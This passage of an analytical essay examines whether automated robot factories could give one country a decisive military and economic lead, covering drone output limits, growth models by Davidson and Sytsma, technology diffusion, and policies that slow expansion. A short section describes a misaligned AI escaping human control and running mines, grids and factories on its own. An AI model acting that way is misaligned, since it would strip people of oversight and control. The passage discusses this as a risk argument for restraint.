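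However, this would be slow at the growth rates in Situational Awareness, where Aschenbrenner suggests that the economy might grow by tens of per cent a year. A country making 10 million drones a year would need more than 17 years to reach a billion a year if output grew by 30 per cent annually, but less than seven if it doubled every year. Aschenbrenner could reply that drone factories would grow much faster than the rest of the economy, as they have in Ukraine.

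Binder's argument is about the quantity of weapons and does not assume superintelligence. He expects an automated economy to outproduce any rival in every kind of weapon, while needing no workers in its arms factories and fewer and fewer soldiers. A small country with automated factories could then have more firepower than a populous country without them. He adds that many countries have enough raw materials for an enormous industrial base.

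He also calculates the value of a head start. If production in two countries doubles every T years and one starts L years earlier, it produces 2^(L/T) times as much as the other. A two-year lead therefore means four times the production if doubling takes one year, twice if it takes two years, and only 1.26 times if it takes six.

A follower with a quarter of the leader's production could still make as many weapons by spending a larger share of its output on them. If the leader spent 5 per cent of its output on arms, the follower would have to spend 20 per cent. That would leave the follower less to invest in new factories, so it might fall further behind in production, but it could keep up in weapons for a while. If the leader were four years ahead, the follower would have to spend 80 per cent, which would be nearly impossible.

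### How one scarce input would limit the total

Suppose a country makes 10 million quadcopters a year and its drone factories double their capacity annually. Each drone has four motors with 10 grams of magnet apiece, or 40 grams in all. The country can obtain 2,000 tonnes of magnets a year for drones, enough for 50 million, and this supply grows by 20 per cent a year. After t years, the number of drones it can make, in millions, is the smaller of

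10 × 2^t (factory capacity) and 50 × 1.2^t (magnet supply).

| Years from now | Factory capacity, millions | Magnets for, millions | Drones made, millions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 50 | 10 |
| 2 | 40 | 72 | 40 |
| 3 | 80 | 86 | 80 |
| 4 | 160 | 104 | 104 |
| 7 | 1,280 | 179 | 179 |
| 10 | 10,240 | 310 | 310 |

Magnet supply doesn't limit output for the first three years. After that, output grows by only 20 per cent a year, however fast the factories multiply, and by the tenth year 97 per cent of their capacity is idle. The same limit, if it applied to both countries, would also reduce the advantage of a head start. A two-year lead would mean 1.44 times the production (1.2²) instead of four times.

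To ease the shortage, engineers could halve the amount of magnet in each drone, which would double output in the tenth year to about 620 million, still only a sixteenth of capacity. A better solution would be to build magnet plants as fast as drone factories, which an automated industrial base could eventually do. Binder's growth rates assume that all inputs expand together. Scarce inputs would therefore matter most in the early years, or to a country that had to buy them from a rival. On magnets, China would start with a large advantage over the United States.

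### Whether larger numbers would win a war

Aschenbrenner's main historical example is the Gulf War of 1991, when an American-led coalition defeated Iraq's army in 100 hours of ground fighting. The war killed 292 coalition troops and 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis. Situational Awareness notes that the coalition barely matched Iraq in troops, tanks and artillery. It won because it had guided weapons, better sensors and better aircraft. The example is good evidence for the value of a technological lead but offers little support for the argument from quantity.

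In Ukraine, large numbers of drones have often helped the defender. Yegor Firsov, a serviceman quoted by UA.News, says that Russian assault groups once had dozens of people and now often have only a few, because Ukrainian drones watch and attack anyone who moves. Both armies have millions of drones, so the war doesn't show what would happen if one side had many times more than the other.

Factories can mass-produce defences too. In 2026 the Pentagon sent its Central Command more than 24,000 counter-drone systems and about 1,300 attack drones, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Delivers Over 25,000 Drones, Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM*. Interceptor drones often use the same motors as other quadcopters, as Tollast notes, so the same suppliers can serve attack and defence.

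Whether a defender with less industry could hold out against drones depends on how much it costs to stop each one. Suppose the attacker builds 4,000 long-range drones, and the defender can spend a quarter as much on interceptors that each cost a tenth as much as a drone. The defender gets 10,000 interceptors. If it needs two to bring down each drone, it can stop all 4,000, but if it needs four, 1,500 get through. A new design can quickly change the number needed. Russia's jet-powered drones are faster than most Ukrainian interceptors, according to Kyiv Independent's *China tightens export controls on components for Russian drones*.

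Drones also have to reach the fighting. About 150 large lorries could carry a million FPV drones weighing 3 kilograms each with their warheads, so weight is a minor problem on land. Range is a bigger problem, because most small drones fly a few tens of kilometres at most. That is enough in Ukraine, where the armies face each other across a front line. In a war across the Pacific, ships or aircraft would have to carry the drones close to the enemy, who could attack those ships and aircraft before they launched the drones. Long-range drones avoid this problem but need more materials and larger engines.

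Stockpiled drones may be of little use by the time a war begins. In Ukraine, drone software and components can need updating within weeks, according to AviationPros. The ability to produce new designs quickly may therefore be more useful than a huge stockpile. This would favour automated factories if AI could redesign the drones and reprogram the production lines within days.

Factories are also targets. Russian strikes have forced Ukrainian manufacturers to spread production over many sites, and some landlords refuse to rent to them. Ukraine attacks plants that supply Russia's missile and drone makers. Automated factories could disperse more easily, or move underground, because they would not need workers nearby. But they would still need electricity, and new transformers can take years to arrive, so an attack on the grid could stop thousands of undamaged factories for a long time.

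Nuclear weapons would let a country with few factories inflict terrible losses on one with many. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could overcome even this. He suggests in Situational Awareness that better sensors could locate submarines, mouse-sized drones could sabotage missiles, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every missile. Of these, only the interceptors depend mainly on how many a country can build. If a rival launched 200 warheads and the defences had a 99 per cent chance of stopping each one, the chance that at least one got through would be 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87 per cent. At 99.9 per cent, it would still be about 18 per cent. These figures assume that failures are independent. Adding interceptors would help less if the same decoy could fool all of them.

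Finding every submarine and disabling every missile would require inventions that do not yet exist. A lead in production alone would therefore matter most against countries without nuclear weapons.

More weapons may not get a government what it wants, even against a much weaker country. The American economy was more than a thousand times the size of Afghanistan's, yet the United States withdrew in 2021 and the Taliban returned to power. Like most wars, this one had limited aims, and the United States committed only a fraction of its resources to it.

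Machines could weaken this restraint. A government that lost robots instead of soldiers could fight longer before voters objected. Binder also expects governments that need no soldiers or taxpayers to have less reason to listen to their citizens. Robots might make occupation easier too. Aschenbrenner imagines a dictator using millions of robot police and mass surveillance to control a population, and an occupying army could try the same. Afghanistan is therefore a weaker guide to wars fought by machines.

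### Why civilian robot factories would alarm rivals

A country that wanted houses and hospitals would build much the same machines as one that wanted weapons. Binder offers this as a reason for hope, since the machines that could build drones could also raise everyone's standard of living. A rival government would worry that machines built for civilian use could also make drones.

Civilian and military manufacturing already overlap in drones. Drone batteries use the same kind of cells as electric cars. China withheld batteries from the American drone maker Skydio in December 2024. A RUSI commentary describes fast-changing civilian components such as sensors and batteries as critical to Ukraine's drones. Workshops can also turn ordinary parts into weapons late in production. According to Romanenko, Russian teams receive compact kits and add propellers and warheads at scattered warehouses.

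China's latest export controls separate civilian from military goods in two ways. The first is a technical threshold. From 18 November 2026, exporters need a licence for certain drones with a range of at least 300 kilometres, and for electric motors that meet minimum levels of voltage, power and power per kilogram. The second is a declaration of who will use the goods and for what purpose, as El Español's *China restringe la exportación de componentes para drones* (2026) explains. The thresholds leave gaps. The Kyiv Independent lists anti-jamming antennas, navigation modules and other parts of Russian drones that remain uncontrolled. China also controls some ordinary construction equipment. It now requires licences for tunnel-boring machines and some excavators going to countries with which it has disputes, according to Yeni Şafak's *China tightens drone export controls amid security concerns*.

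Neither method would work well for general-purpose robots. Few civilians need a drone that flies 300 kilometres, so a limit on range catches mostly military models. But the owner of a robot arm that drills holes in car doors could reprogram it to drill them in drone frames, and any earlier declaration about its use would then be false. Inspectors could look for warheads and military explosives, which civilian factories don't need, but these might appear only shortly before a war.

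Suppose one country's civilian factories can make 100 million small machines a year, while a rival's arms factories make 10 million drones. If the first country retooled a fifth of its factories, those factories could then match the rival's yearly output in six months. A year later, if its industry had doubled, it would need to retool only a tenth. The rival could not safely wait until it saw the first country making drones, because by then it would be too late to build enough factories of its own.

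Military analysts already judge China partly by what it could make. It makes about 2 million drones a year, mostly for civilian use, but its estimated surge capacity is 500,000 a month, or 6 million a year. With automated factories, such estimates could double every year even if China had no plans for war, and its rivals would have little way of knowing whether it had such plans.

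## Whether a country with a head start would keep it

Binder calculates that if industry doubles every year, a country that pauses for two years will have a quarter of the output of a rival that started out equal and kept growing. If the country could then catch up by copying its rival's machines, the pause would do it little harm, and it could avoid its rival's mistakes. But if it stayed at a quarter of its rival's size or fell further behind, the effects of the pause might be impossible to undo. How dangerous a government considers restraint depends largely on which outcome it expects.

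### When the larger economy pulls away

If two economies grow exponentially at the same rate, their relative sizes never change. An economy eight times as large as another will still be eight times as large after both have doubled ten times, whether each doubling takes 30 years or one. Binder's estimates describe growth of this kind, because he holds technology fixed. A late starter in his model stays behind by the same ratio.

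Growth is *superexponential* when the growth rate itself keeps rising. Machines that build more machines produce only exponential growth, but growth accelerates if the larger stock of machines also does more research, or gains more experience, and so builds better machines. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), illustrates this with the equation

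Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − k·Y0·t)

where Y0 is a country's output at the start, t is the number of years since then, and k is a constant that is the same for every country. The equation follows from assuming a growth rate of k·Y, so that a country with twice the output grows twice as fast. The table compares a leader that starts with an output of 1.5 and a follower that starts with 1. In the superexponential case k is 0.1, so the leader begins by growing at 15 per cent a year and the follower at 10 per cent.

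| Years from now | Both double every year: leader and follower | Leader's share | Superexponential growth: leader and follower | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 and 1 | 60% | 1.5 and 1 | 60% |
| 2 | 6 and 4 | 60% | 2.1 and 1.25 | 63% |
| 4 | 24 and 16 | 60% | 3.75 and 1.7 | 69% |
| 6 | 96 and 64 | 60% | 15 and 2.5 | 86% |
| 6.5 | 136 and 91 | 60% | 60 and 2.9 | 95% |

The leader's output would become infinite after six years and eight months, so physical limits would have to slow its growth before then. The follower stays on the same path as the leader, three years and four months behind. It loses ground because growth accelerates, so the same delay produces a larger and larger gap in output.

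In Davidson's example, two countries grow at today's rate of 3 per cent a year, and one has 50 per cent more output, which puts it about 14 years ahead. If both later reach a point where output doubles every two years, and they are still 14 years apart, the leader is seven doublings ahead, or 128 times as large. A shorter lead could matter too. Davidson and Hadshar used experience curves to derive an accelerating path on which the doubling time halves after every three doublings. On that path, a one-year head start makes the leader twice as large after three years, four times as large after four and a half, and 11 times as large after five and a quarter.

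### Trade, and the things no country makes alone

The equation treats each country as if it grew only from its own output. Countries that trade with one another grow more like a single economy, so a trading bloc's size matters more than a country's. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If all the other countries traded among themselves, they would accelerate faster and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country could outgrow the rest only if it, or its bloc, already had more than half of world output.

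Davidson thinks the leader in AI might come to produce more than half of world output. Britain's share rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, from 1 per cent to 8. If American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the United States would produce more than 70 per cent of the total, and the same calculation gives China two-thirds. The comparison is loose, since Britain started from a very small share and took four centuries. An alliance would pass half sooner. By Davidson's figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together already produce about 50.5 per cent of world output, though losing Canada alone would take them below half. GDP also includes services such as haircuts and hospital care, which don't help build factories, and China is the largest manufacturer.

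Leaving the world market would hurt a country because no country makes everything it needs. Without trade, the United States would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about printing advanced chips. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level. A country that had more than half of world output would still have more than half, and could begin to outgrow the others. It could also use the threat of ending trade to negotiate a deal that left it on course to dominate, or withdraw from trade gradually.

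Davidson thinks a government might accept such a loss because it would be short. If output doubled every week, the economy would recover within two weeks. If output doubled every year, recovery would take 19 months, which would be much harder to ask of voters. The loss might also be unequal. If the output of a country with 55 per cent of the world total fell to a third of its former level while the rest of the world's fell only to half, the country's share would drop to 45 per cent and it would lose the majority it needed.

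### Copying the leader's technology

*Technological diffusion* is the spread of a technology from those who developed it to others, by trade, copying or theft. Davidson finds this objection the most convincing. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades while adopting existing technologies. A follower can learn a lot just from seeing that something works. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, it published a graph of how performance improved with more computation, and Davidson thinks this made similar systems much easier to build. Followers can also train their AI on the answers of any model they can pay to use, or buy a robot and take it apart.

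Know-how that is hard to write down spreads less easily. *The Dynamic Theory of Economic Complexity* (2025) describes cotton spinning, which was so difficult that successful commercial mills came decades after the patents. Samuel Slater, who had learned the work in England, then developed the first viable American mill within a year. One person was enough to carry the technology across the Atlantic, but at first it spread mostly to places near his mill, and Rhode Island and the rest of New England pulled ahead.

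To stop diffusion, a government would have to ban its companies from selling many of their best products abroad. That would make the country poorer, even as its share of world output grew. Davidson doubts that the United States would do this to other democracies. It might happen if a small group seized power and used obedient AI to control the economy. More plausibly, an American-led bloc could extend today's export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries, or China could lead a bloc of its own.

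Rivals would work just as hard to get the technology. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, advises the United States to keep its technology from helping China's AI development, and to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China gets it first.

### Where the factories would be

Even a country far ahead in AI might not have most of the new factories. Davidson points out that AI is worth most when it can direct workers and machines, and that most of the world's workers and machines are outside the United States. American AI companies would therefore compete to sell their services abroad, for example to German manufacturers. The AI would show German workers how to build robots with the equipment they already had, and those robots would build the next generation of robots in Germany too. If the US government banned such sales, American companies would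 lose a lot of revenue, possibly to Chinese competitors.

It is less clear who would profit. A single American AI company could charge monopoly prices and keep most of the gain, whereas competition between several would leave more of it with the German firms. American companies might also buy the factories, or instruct their AI not to help anyone copy its designs. But the German government could still tax the machines, because they would be in Germany.

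The robot industry in 2026 partly supports this argument. Most humanoid robots come from China, although Davidson regards the United States as the leader in AI. Poorer countries may have to wait longer. Anthropic (2025) found that people in rich countries use its AI much more. Use in Singapore, for example, was 4.6 times what the country's population would predict. If heavy users gain the most, AI could reverse the recent tendency of poorer countries to catch up with richer ones.

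### Whether copying would be fast enough

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of AI 2027, thinks ordinary copying would be too slow to matter, because engineers who take apart a foreign robot work at human speed. If superintelligence let one country advance at a hundred times the normal pace, and its competitors needed a year to copy a robot, the leader would make another century's worth of normal progress in that year. Kokotajlo also expects fewer leaks, because AI systems would hold the secrets and no human employee would know them.

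Davidson replied that the followers would have AI too, and that if AI can speed up invention, it should also speed up copying. Kokotajlo answered that during an intelligence explosion, AI six months behind would be far weaker. Davidson accepted that this could make copying too slow for a while. But he expects software progress to level off eventually, and other countries would then get AI about as good as the leader's. If factories were still multiplying at that point, those countries might have years to catch up.

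The disagreement is therefore mostly about how fast factories can multiply. A country with a quarter of the world's machinery would have to triple its stock within six months to match everyone else's, even if nobody else built anything. That means doubling about every four months, whereas in Binder's model even the first doubling of electricity output takes several years. Kokotajlo's argument is strong for software but much weaker for mines and power stations, unless superintelligence makes building them several times faster than Binder estimates.

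Davidson makes a similar calculation for a single company. If the company had $1 trillion of physical capital and nine months before rivals matched its AI, it would have to double its capital every month to overtake the rest of the world's roughly $400 trillion. He considers this plausible but unlikely.

Faster progress can also shorten a lead, as Kokotajlo noticed when he corrected his earlier argument. Suppose followers learn 100 useful ideas a year from public sources, and the leader has 50 that it keeps secret, which puts it six months ahead. If public research becomes ten times as fast, followers need only 18 days to learn 50 ideas, and the leader would need 500 secrets to stay six months ahead.

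Under superexponential growth, the leader pulls further ahead only if its doubling time shrinks proportionally more than its lead time. Suppose the lead is two years and the doubling time falls from one year to three months. If the lead stays at two years, the leader goes from 4 times the follower's size to 256 times. If faster copying cuts the lead to six months, the ratio stays at 4, and if it cuts the lead to three months, the ratio falls to 2.

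A leader that paused would also give its followers less to copy. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this for AI research. In the model, diffusion from the leader closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap each month, so it slows down as the follower gets closer, and the follower must close the rest of the gap through its own research. Gan assumes that a follower six months behind would take 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped, taking both numbers from the AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027. Gan calculates from these numbers that about 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress must come from diffusion. With as much computing power as the leader, the follower would catch up in 4.4 months. A pause is therefore least risky for a leader whose rivals depend on copying it.

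### A dangerous precedent, and resources in space

Countries might also hesitate to leave others behind because they could be left behind next. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy, 51 of whom form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. Anyone who foresaw this might prefer a rule against anyone outgrowing the others.

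Davidson doubts that this fear would stop a determined leader, because a single country could prevent its own regions from breaking away and a shared ideology might hold a bloc together. The first reason seems right. The second is weaker for an alliance in which one member produces half the output, because the smaller members would have good reason to worry about what came next.

He concludes that the leading country, or more plausibly a bloc, probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a deliberate, well-coordinated effort to block diffusion. He is unsure whether any government would make that effort.

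Even a very large lead might be temporary, because the leader's growth would slow once it reached the limits of technology, and other countries could then catch up. Davidson suggests that the leader could make its lead permanent by claiming resources in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country with 90 per cent of world output might take 90 per cent of the solar system and keep it. Whether a country with 60 per cent could take nearly everything depends on how much of an advantage the first to arrive would have, which nobody knows. This matters only in the very long run, and a government deciding whether to allow robot factories would have more immediate worries.

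### RAND's model of a widening lead

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, examines the same question without assuming that anyone sets out to dominate. A *decisive economic advantage* is a lead that widens by its own feedback until rivals can no longer catch up. The model has two economies and follows the gaps between them:

dx/dt = φ + λx·x + β·min(z, h)

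dz/dt = ξ + ρ·x + λz·z − τ·max(z − h, 0)

dh/dt = ψ + μ·y + λh·h

- x is the leader's advantage in the quality of its AI, z in how widely it uses AI, h in the hardware to run it, and y in income. All are logarithms, so 0 means equality and 0.69 means a twofold lead.
- φ, ξ and ψ are the head start, which fades after a set time.
- λx, λz and λh are the rates at which each gap grows or shrinks by itself. Copying makes them negative.
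- β measures how much using AI improves it, ρ how much better AI increases its use, and μ how much extra income goes into hardware.
- τ is how strongly a shortage of hardware holds back the use of AI.

Suppose hardware is plentiful, and copying alone would shrink the gaps in quality and use by 20 per cent a year (λx = λz = −0.2). The leader starts ahead by a factor of two in both. The result depends on β and ρ, which measure how strongly each gap widens the other. If both are 0.1, copying narrows the gaps faster than they widen each other, and after ten years the leader is ahead by a factor of only 1.3 in each. If both are 0.3, the gaps widen despite copying, and the leader is ahead by a factor of 6.6 after ten years. In general, when both λx and λz are negative, the lead widens if β·ρ is greater than λx·λz.

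Sytsma distinguishes four cases, according to whether AI hardware is scarce and how quickly investment in other capital responds to higher productivity.

| | Enough AI hardware | Too little AI hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Investment responds quickly | The lead widens if better AI and wider use reinforce each other faster than copying closes the gaps | The lead widens if the leader's extra income buys enough hardware to ease the shortage |
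| Investment responds slowly | The same condition applies, but the income gap opens later | The lead widens if income, hardware, AI and other capital gradually reinforce one another |

A shortage of hardware therefore does not necessarily help the follower, because the richer country can afford to build its way out first.

### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times over 20 years, with head starts of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and randomly chosen values for most of the other quantities. Evidence for the ranges is thin:

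| Quantity | Range | Where the range comes from |
|---|---|---|
| λx, change in the AI quality gap | −0.30 to 0.50 | Obsolescence of past research; estimates of how AI could speed up software research |
| λz, change in the gap in use | −0.36 to −0.09 | The spread of smartphones |
| λh, change in the hardware gap | −0.37 to −0.10 | Time taken to build chip factories and data centres |
| μ, extra income spent on hardware | 0.003 to 0.10 | Today's cloud spending; wartime mobilisation |
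| β and ρ, feedback between quality and use | 0 to 1 | No precedent |
| τ, effect of a hardware shortage | 0.1 to 0.9 | No precedent |
| Productivity of AI labour relative to human labour | 1 to 16 times | Longer working hours and possible greater efficiency |

The two economies converged in about 21 per cent of the runs. In about 51 per cent, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years, which means growing about 26 percentage points faster every year. The remaining 28 per cent also count as diverging, but in those runs the leader was on average only 30 per cent richer after 20 years. Longer head starts hardly changed how often the economies diverged, but they made a hundredfold gap more common. The gap reached that size in 39 per cent of runs with slow investment and a three-month head start, and in 62 per cent of runs with fast investment and a two-year head start.

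These percentages depend heavily on the range for λx. Whenever λx is positive, a lead in AI adds to itself faster than copying erodes it, and the model always diverges. The range is −0.30 to 0.50, so about 2,500 runs, or five-eighths of the total, had to diverge. Of the other 1,500 or so, more than half converged and only 82 reached a hundredfold gap. The simulations are therefore poor evidence that a lasting lead is likely, and Sytsma does not offer them as a forecast. They are better evidence that an enormous lead would be rare unless AI progress fed on itself faster than others could copy it.

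The upper limit of 0.50 also depends on a guess about diffusion. Sytsma assumes that AI makes software research four times as fast, that half of this progress matters for the wider economy, and that a quarter of the resulting advantage remains after others copy the technology. If only a tenth remained, the same calculation would give about 0.2.

### How much a late response achieves

Sytsma then takes the runs that reached a hundredfold gap and tests whether the follower could have prevented that gap by acting once the leader was five times as rich. One policy, which he calls full-stack denial, restricts the leader's access to chips and supply chains. The other, ecosystem containment, uses technical standards and purchasing rules to limit the spread of the leader's AI in other countries. The table shows how often each policy kept the gap below a hundredfold.

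| Policy | Lead in AI reinforces itself | Lead in AI does not reinforce itself |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3% | 30% |
| Medium denial | 6% | 68% |
| Strong denial | 12% | 93% |
| Strong containment | 1% | 19% |

In runs where the lead in AI reinforced itself, strong denial worked about 25 per cent of the time if the follower acted early, compared with 12 per cent at a fivefold gap. Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. That conclusion fits these runs better than the others, where strong denial succeeded 93 per cent of the time at a fivefold gap and weak denial only 30 per cent. However, the second group had only about 80 runs.

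The two columns have very different implications for a government considering a pause. If leads grow mainly through investment and experience, the government can wait, watch its rival, and still respond several years later, but if AI progress speeds up further AI progress, even a forceful response will usually come too late.

The model leaves out much that could help a country that starts behind. It has no explicit trade between the two economies, so American AI cannot fill German factories with robots. It also omits alliances against the leader and the possibility of losing control of an AI system. Its hardware is mainly chips and data centres, so its results have little bearing on how fast mines or steel mills would spread.

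Sytsma also assumes that AI is a perfect substitute for human labour, so enough of it can replace people in every job. He shows that a lead can still widen if AI is an imperfect substitute, although wider use of AI adds less to income while people still do much of the work. But if some tasks that limit total output always needed people, the leader would reach that limit first, and the follower could catch up.

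### Evidence that would show which way things were going

Davidson and Sytsma agree that the size of a head start matters less than whether the leader's advantages build on one another faster than others can copy them. They differ about what happens if governments do nothing special. Davidson expects so much diffusion that only a deliberate effort could stop it. In Sytsma's model, a lead can become permanent without anyone intending it.

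The most useful evidence would be how long other countries take to make routine use of a new robot or production method after the leading country first uses it. If that delay shrank more slowly than the doubling time of industry, the leader's advantage would be growing.

It would also help to know whether foreign manufacturers can buy the same AI as domestic ones, and how soon their factories become equally productive. Sytsma suggests tracking how fast countries put AI to use, how much they invest in hardware, and how much their AI improves through use. Followers would find it hard to catch up with a robot maker whose costs fell mainly because of secret data from its own factories, whereas better motors from shared suppliers would lower costs for followers too.

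Output figures would give a much later warning. In the superexponential example above, the leader's share rises only from 60 to 63 per cent in the first two years, which a good harvest or a shift in exchange rates could explain. It reaches 69 per cent after four years and 95 per cent only two and a half years later.

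## Why and how a government might hold the expansion back

A government that limited automated factories would give up income and might fall permanently behind a rival that did not. It would need strong reasons to accept that risk, and it would also need rules that worked.

### Jobs, land and electricity bills

Robots would push down wages for the jobs they could do. If a $30,000 robot worked around the clock for three years and its computing cost $3 an hour, its labour would cost just over $4 an hour, and few employers would pay a person much more for the same work. The robots' owners would gain, but people who live on wages would lose unless the government shared the profits with them. A limit on the number of robots would protect wages by keeping machine labour scarce.

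These losses might come late. Binder expects investors to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers at first, so factories might employ more people while the boom lasted. Manual workers might have little reason to oppose robots until there were enough robots to replace them, and by then the robots' owners would be richer and harder to resist. Rising prices could anger voters sooner. Binder thinks physical goods would become more expensive at first because robot makers would compete with everyone else for materials and machines.

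Neighbours of a new factory would object to its noise, its pollution and the land it took, while most of the profit went elsewhere. Data centres, the large computer sites on which AI runs, already push up other people's electricity bills. CBS News' *Denton City Council unanimously approves 90-day data center moratorium* describes a Cornell University study of four American power grids between 2020 and 2025. The study found that data centres raised wholesale prices most where the grid was already stretched, and that in 2025 the extra cost fell hardest on poorer rural households. An industrial base that doubled every year would soon need far more electricity than data centres do. If it burned coal and gas, the damage to the climate would also harm people far from the factories.

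### Citizens' hold over the state

Governments need their citizens to pay taxes and serve as soldiers, so citizens can demand something in return. Binder argues that this need has supported political accountability and that full automation could remove the need in every state. A government that taxed robot factories and fought with drones could ignore its people, as many rulers of oil-rich states already do.

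Oil does not always have this effect. Norway has stayed democratic with enormous oil revenues, probably because it had elected governments and independent courts long before it found the oil. Established democracies might likewise cope better with automation than countries where voters already cannot remove their rulers. But unlike a fully automated state, the Norwegian state still needs people for almost everything except pumping oil.

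Rulers have little reason to act on this danger, because they would gain freedom at citizens' expense. So citizens would have to demand limits on the factories, or a share in owning them, while the government still depended on citizens' work.

### AI in control of the machines

An AI is *misaligned* if it pursues goals that its developers did not intend. As long as people run the power stations and make the chips, a misaligned AI needs human help to keep running. In an automated industrial base, AI would operate the mines, the grid and the robot factories. If that AI escaped human control, it could repair itself and expand without human help.

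Joe Carlsmith makes the general argument for holding AI back in an essay on "capability restraint", meaning deliberate limits on AI development. He argues that making each generation of AI safe takes time, and that developers who build the next one too soon could lose control. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, thinks a government could reasonably forbid risky development until a neutral third party had certified that it met clear safety standards. He compares this to the evidence regulators demand for nuclear power and commercial flight. He is fairly pessimistic about such domestic rules, and more so about international ones.

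The essay is about AI development. A limit on factories would help in a different way, by keeping people necessary for longer, but it could also backfire. Carlsmith worries about an overhang, in which AI progress builds up behind a limit and society has not adapted to it. If AI kept improving while a government blocked robots, lifting the ban later would release much more capable machines into a country with no experience of them.

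### Public opinion

American voters already dislike the data centres that AI needs. More than 70 per cent oppose one in their area, a larger share than oppose a nuclear power plant, according to a Gallup poll cited in Axios' *The data center era that's reshaping America* (2026). In Virginia, which has more data centres than anywhere else, support for them has halved in three years. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) reports that communities in ten states voted on 41 local measures about data centres on 3 November 2026, and 40 of the results favoured new limits. In a CBS News exit poll, most voters thought AI did more harm than good. Most Republicans and most Democrats opposed a data centre in their community.

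These results don't show that most people want to stop automation. Someone can oppose a building next door and still want it built elsewhere in the country. The 41 communities were also not a random sample, because measures reach the ballot where people already care about the issue. Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America's Data Center Pipeline* (2026) notes that most of the winning candidates for governor promised to make data centres pay for their use of the grid, not to stop them. Robot factories might be more popular if they brought work, but construction jobs have not prevented local opposition to data centres. One site near Atlanta employed about 1,200 tradespeople a day, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia has no peers for data center construction* (2026), yet almost 40 local governments in Georgia have approved pauses on new data centres.

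### How much delay slows growth

Permits and queues for grid connections delay new capital. The table applies the lag formula, g·exp(gL) = g0, to an economy that would grow at g0 = 0.8 a year without delay, and includes a cap for comparison.

| Rule | Growth rate a year | Doubling time | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 0.80 | 10 months | 3,000-fold |
| 2-year delay on all capital | 0.38 | 1.8 years | 43-fold |
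| 5-year delay on all capital | 0.24 | 2.9 years | 11-fold |
| 10-year delay on all capital | 0.16 | 4.3 years | 5-fold |
| Cap at twice the present size | 0 once industry reaches the cap | None | 2-fold |

Even with a ten-year permitting delay, industry would grow several times as fast as it does today. Reducing growth to 3 per cent a year would require a delay of about 109 years, so a government could not keep growth near present rates through slow permits alone.

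Real permits would slow growth less than the table suggests. The formula assumes that firms have already bought steel and machines that they cannot use while they wait, but a firm waiting for a permit has usually bought little more than land. It can keep using its other capital and apply early for factories it will need later. At a growth rate of 0.8 a year, a firm facing a five-year wait would have to apply for about 55 times its current capacity.

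Texas shows what happens when companies apply early for grid connections. In August 2026 its grid operator, ERCOT, had requests for more than 474 gigawatts, about five times the highest demand the Texas grid has ever met, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. About 90 per cent of the projects were data centres. When ERCOT sorted the requests in September, it put 66 gigawatts in its top tier and excluded 302 gigawatts from the first group it would study. Governments can discourage early applications by charging for them. From January 2027, Virginia will require large users to commit for 14 years and provide collateral of up to $1.5 million per megawatt, Rystad Energy reports. A one-gigawatt site could therefore need up to $1.5 billion in collateral.

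### Caps, taxes, required workers and bans

A cap limits the quantity of something industry needs, such as electricity, land, robots or chips. Once industry reaches the cap, it can grow only by using less of that input per product or replacing it with something else. A government can also raise the cap over time. If the government allowed 5 per cent more electricity each year, an industry that could not use electricity more efficiently would double every 14 years. Caps therefore give a government much more control over the growth rate than delays do.

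Whether a cap restrains growth depends on its details. Many of the November ballot measures limited data centres to 25 megawatts each. A company could build four small sites instead of one large one, unless the community also limited the total.

A tax slows growth by taking money that firms would otherwise reinvest. If a government took half of that money and spent it on pensions and hospitals, growth would fall from 0.8 to 0.4 a year, and industry would double every 21 months. If the government put the revenue into new factories, growth would not fall. A tax on robots alone would have to be enormous to slow growth much. Even a 900 per cent tax on both robots and computing would leave industry doubling about every 18 months in Binder's model. Actual tax changes have been far milder. ION Analytics (2026) reports that Arizona has suspended tax credits for data centres for three years, which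 removes a subsidy without adding a new tax.

Rules that require human workers can act as a cap or as a tax. A rule that sets a minimum number of supervisors per robot caps the number of robots, because each added robot requires more supervision. A rule that a factory must keep the 100 people it already employs acts as a tax, since the owner can add robots without limit and the rule costs no more than 100 salaries.

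A ban stops growth completely if people obey it, but few bans cover everything. A measure Kansas voters adopted in November bans "high-impact" data centres for ten years, and only another public vote can reverse it, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). It applies to sites that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, so a company that recycles its cooling water might still be able to build.

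### Limits on data centres in 2025 and 2026

Local opposition has stopped many data center projects. Developers cancelled at least 25 because of it in 2025, up from six in 2024 and two in 2023, according to Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026). Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) reports at least $260 billion of cancelled investment in the first nine months of 2026, half of it from July to September. Developers cancelled more in those three months than in all of 2025. About half of the projects that met local opposition in 2026 failed.

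The total is uncertain. Heatmap thinks its figure is too low, because only about 60 per cent of projects disclose their cost. But the research firm STL Partners, cited in The News International's *Data centre backlash hits $42bn of Europe projects* (2026), puts disrupted American investment at only about $77 billion. Some cancelled projects might never have gone ahead anyway, and others may have moved to another town.

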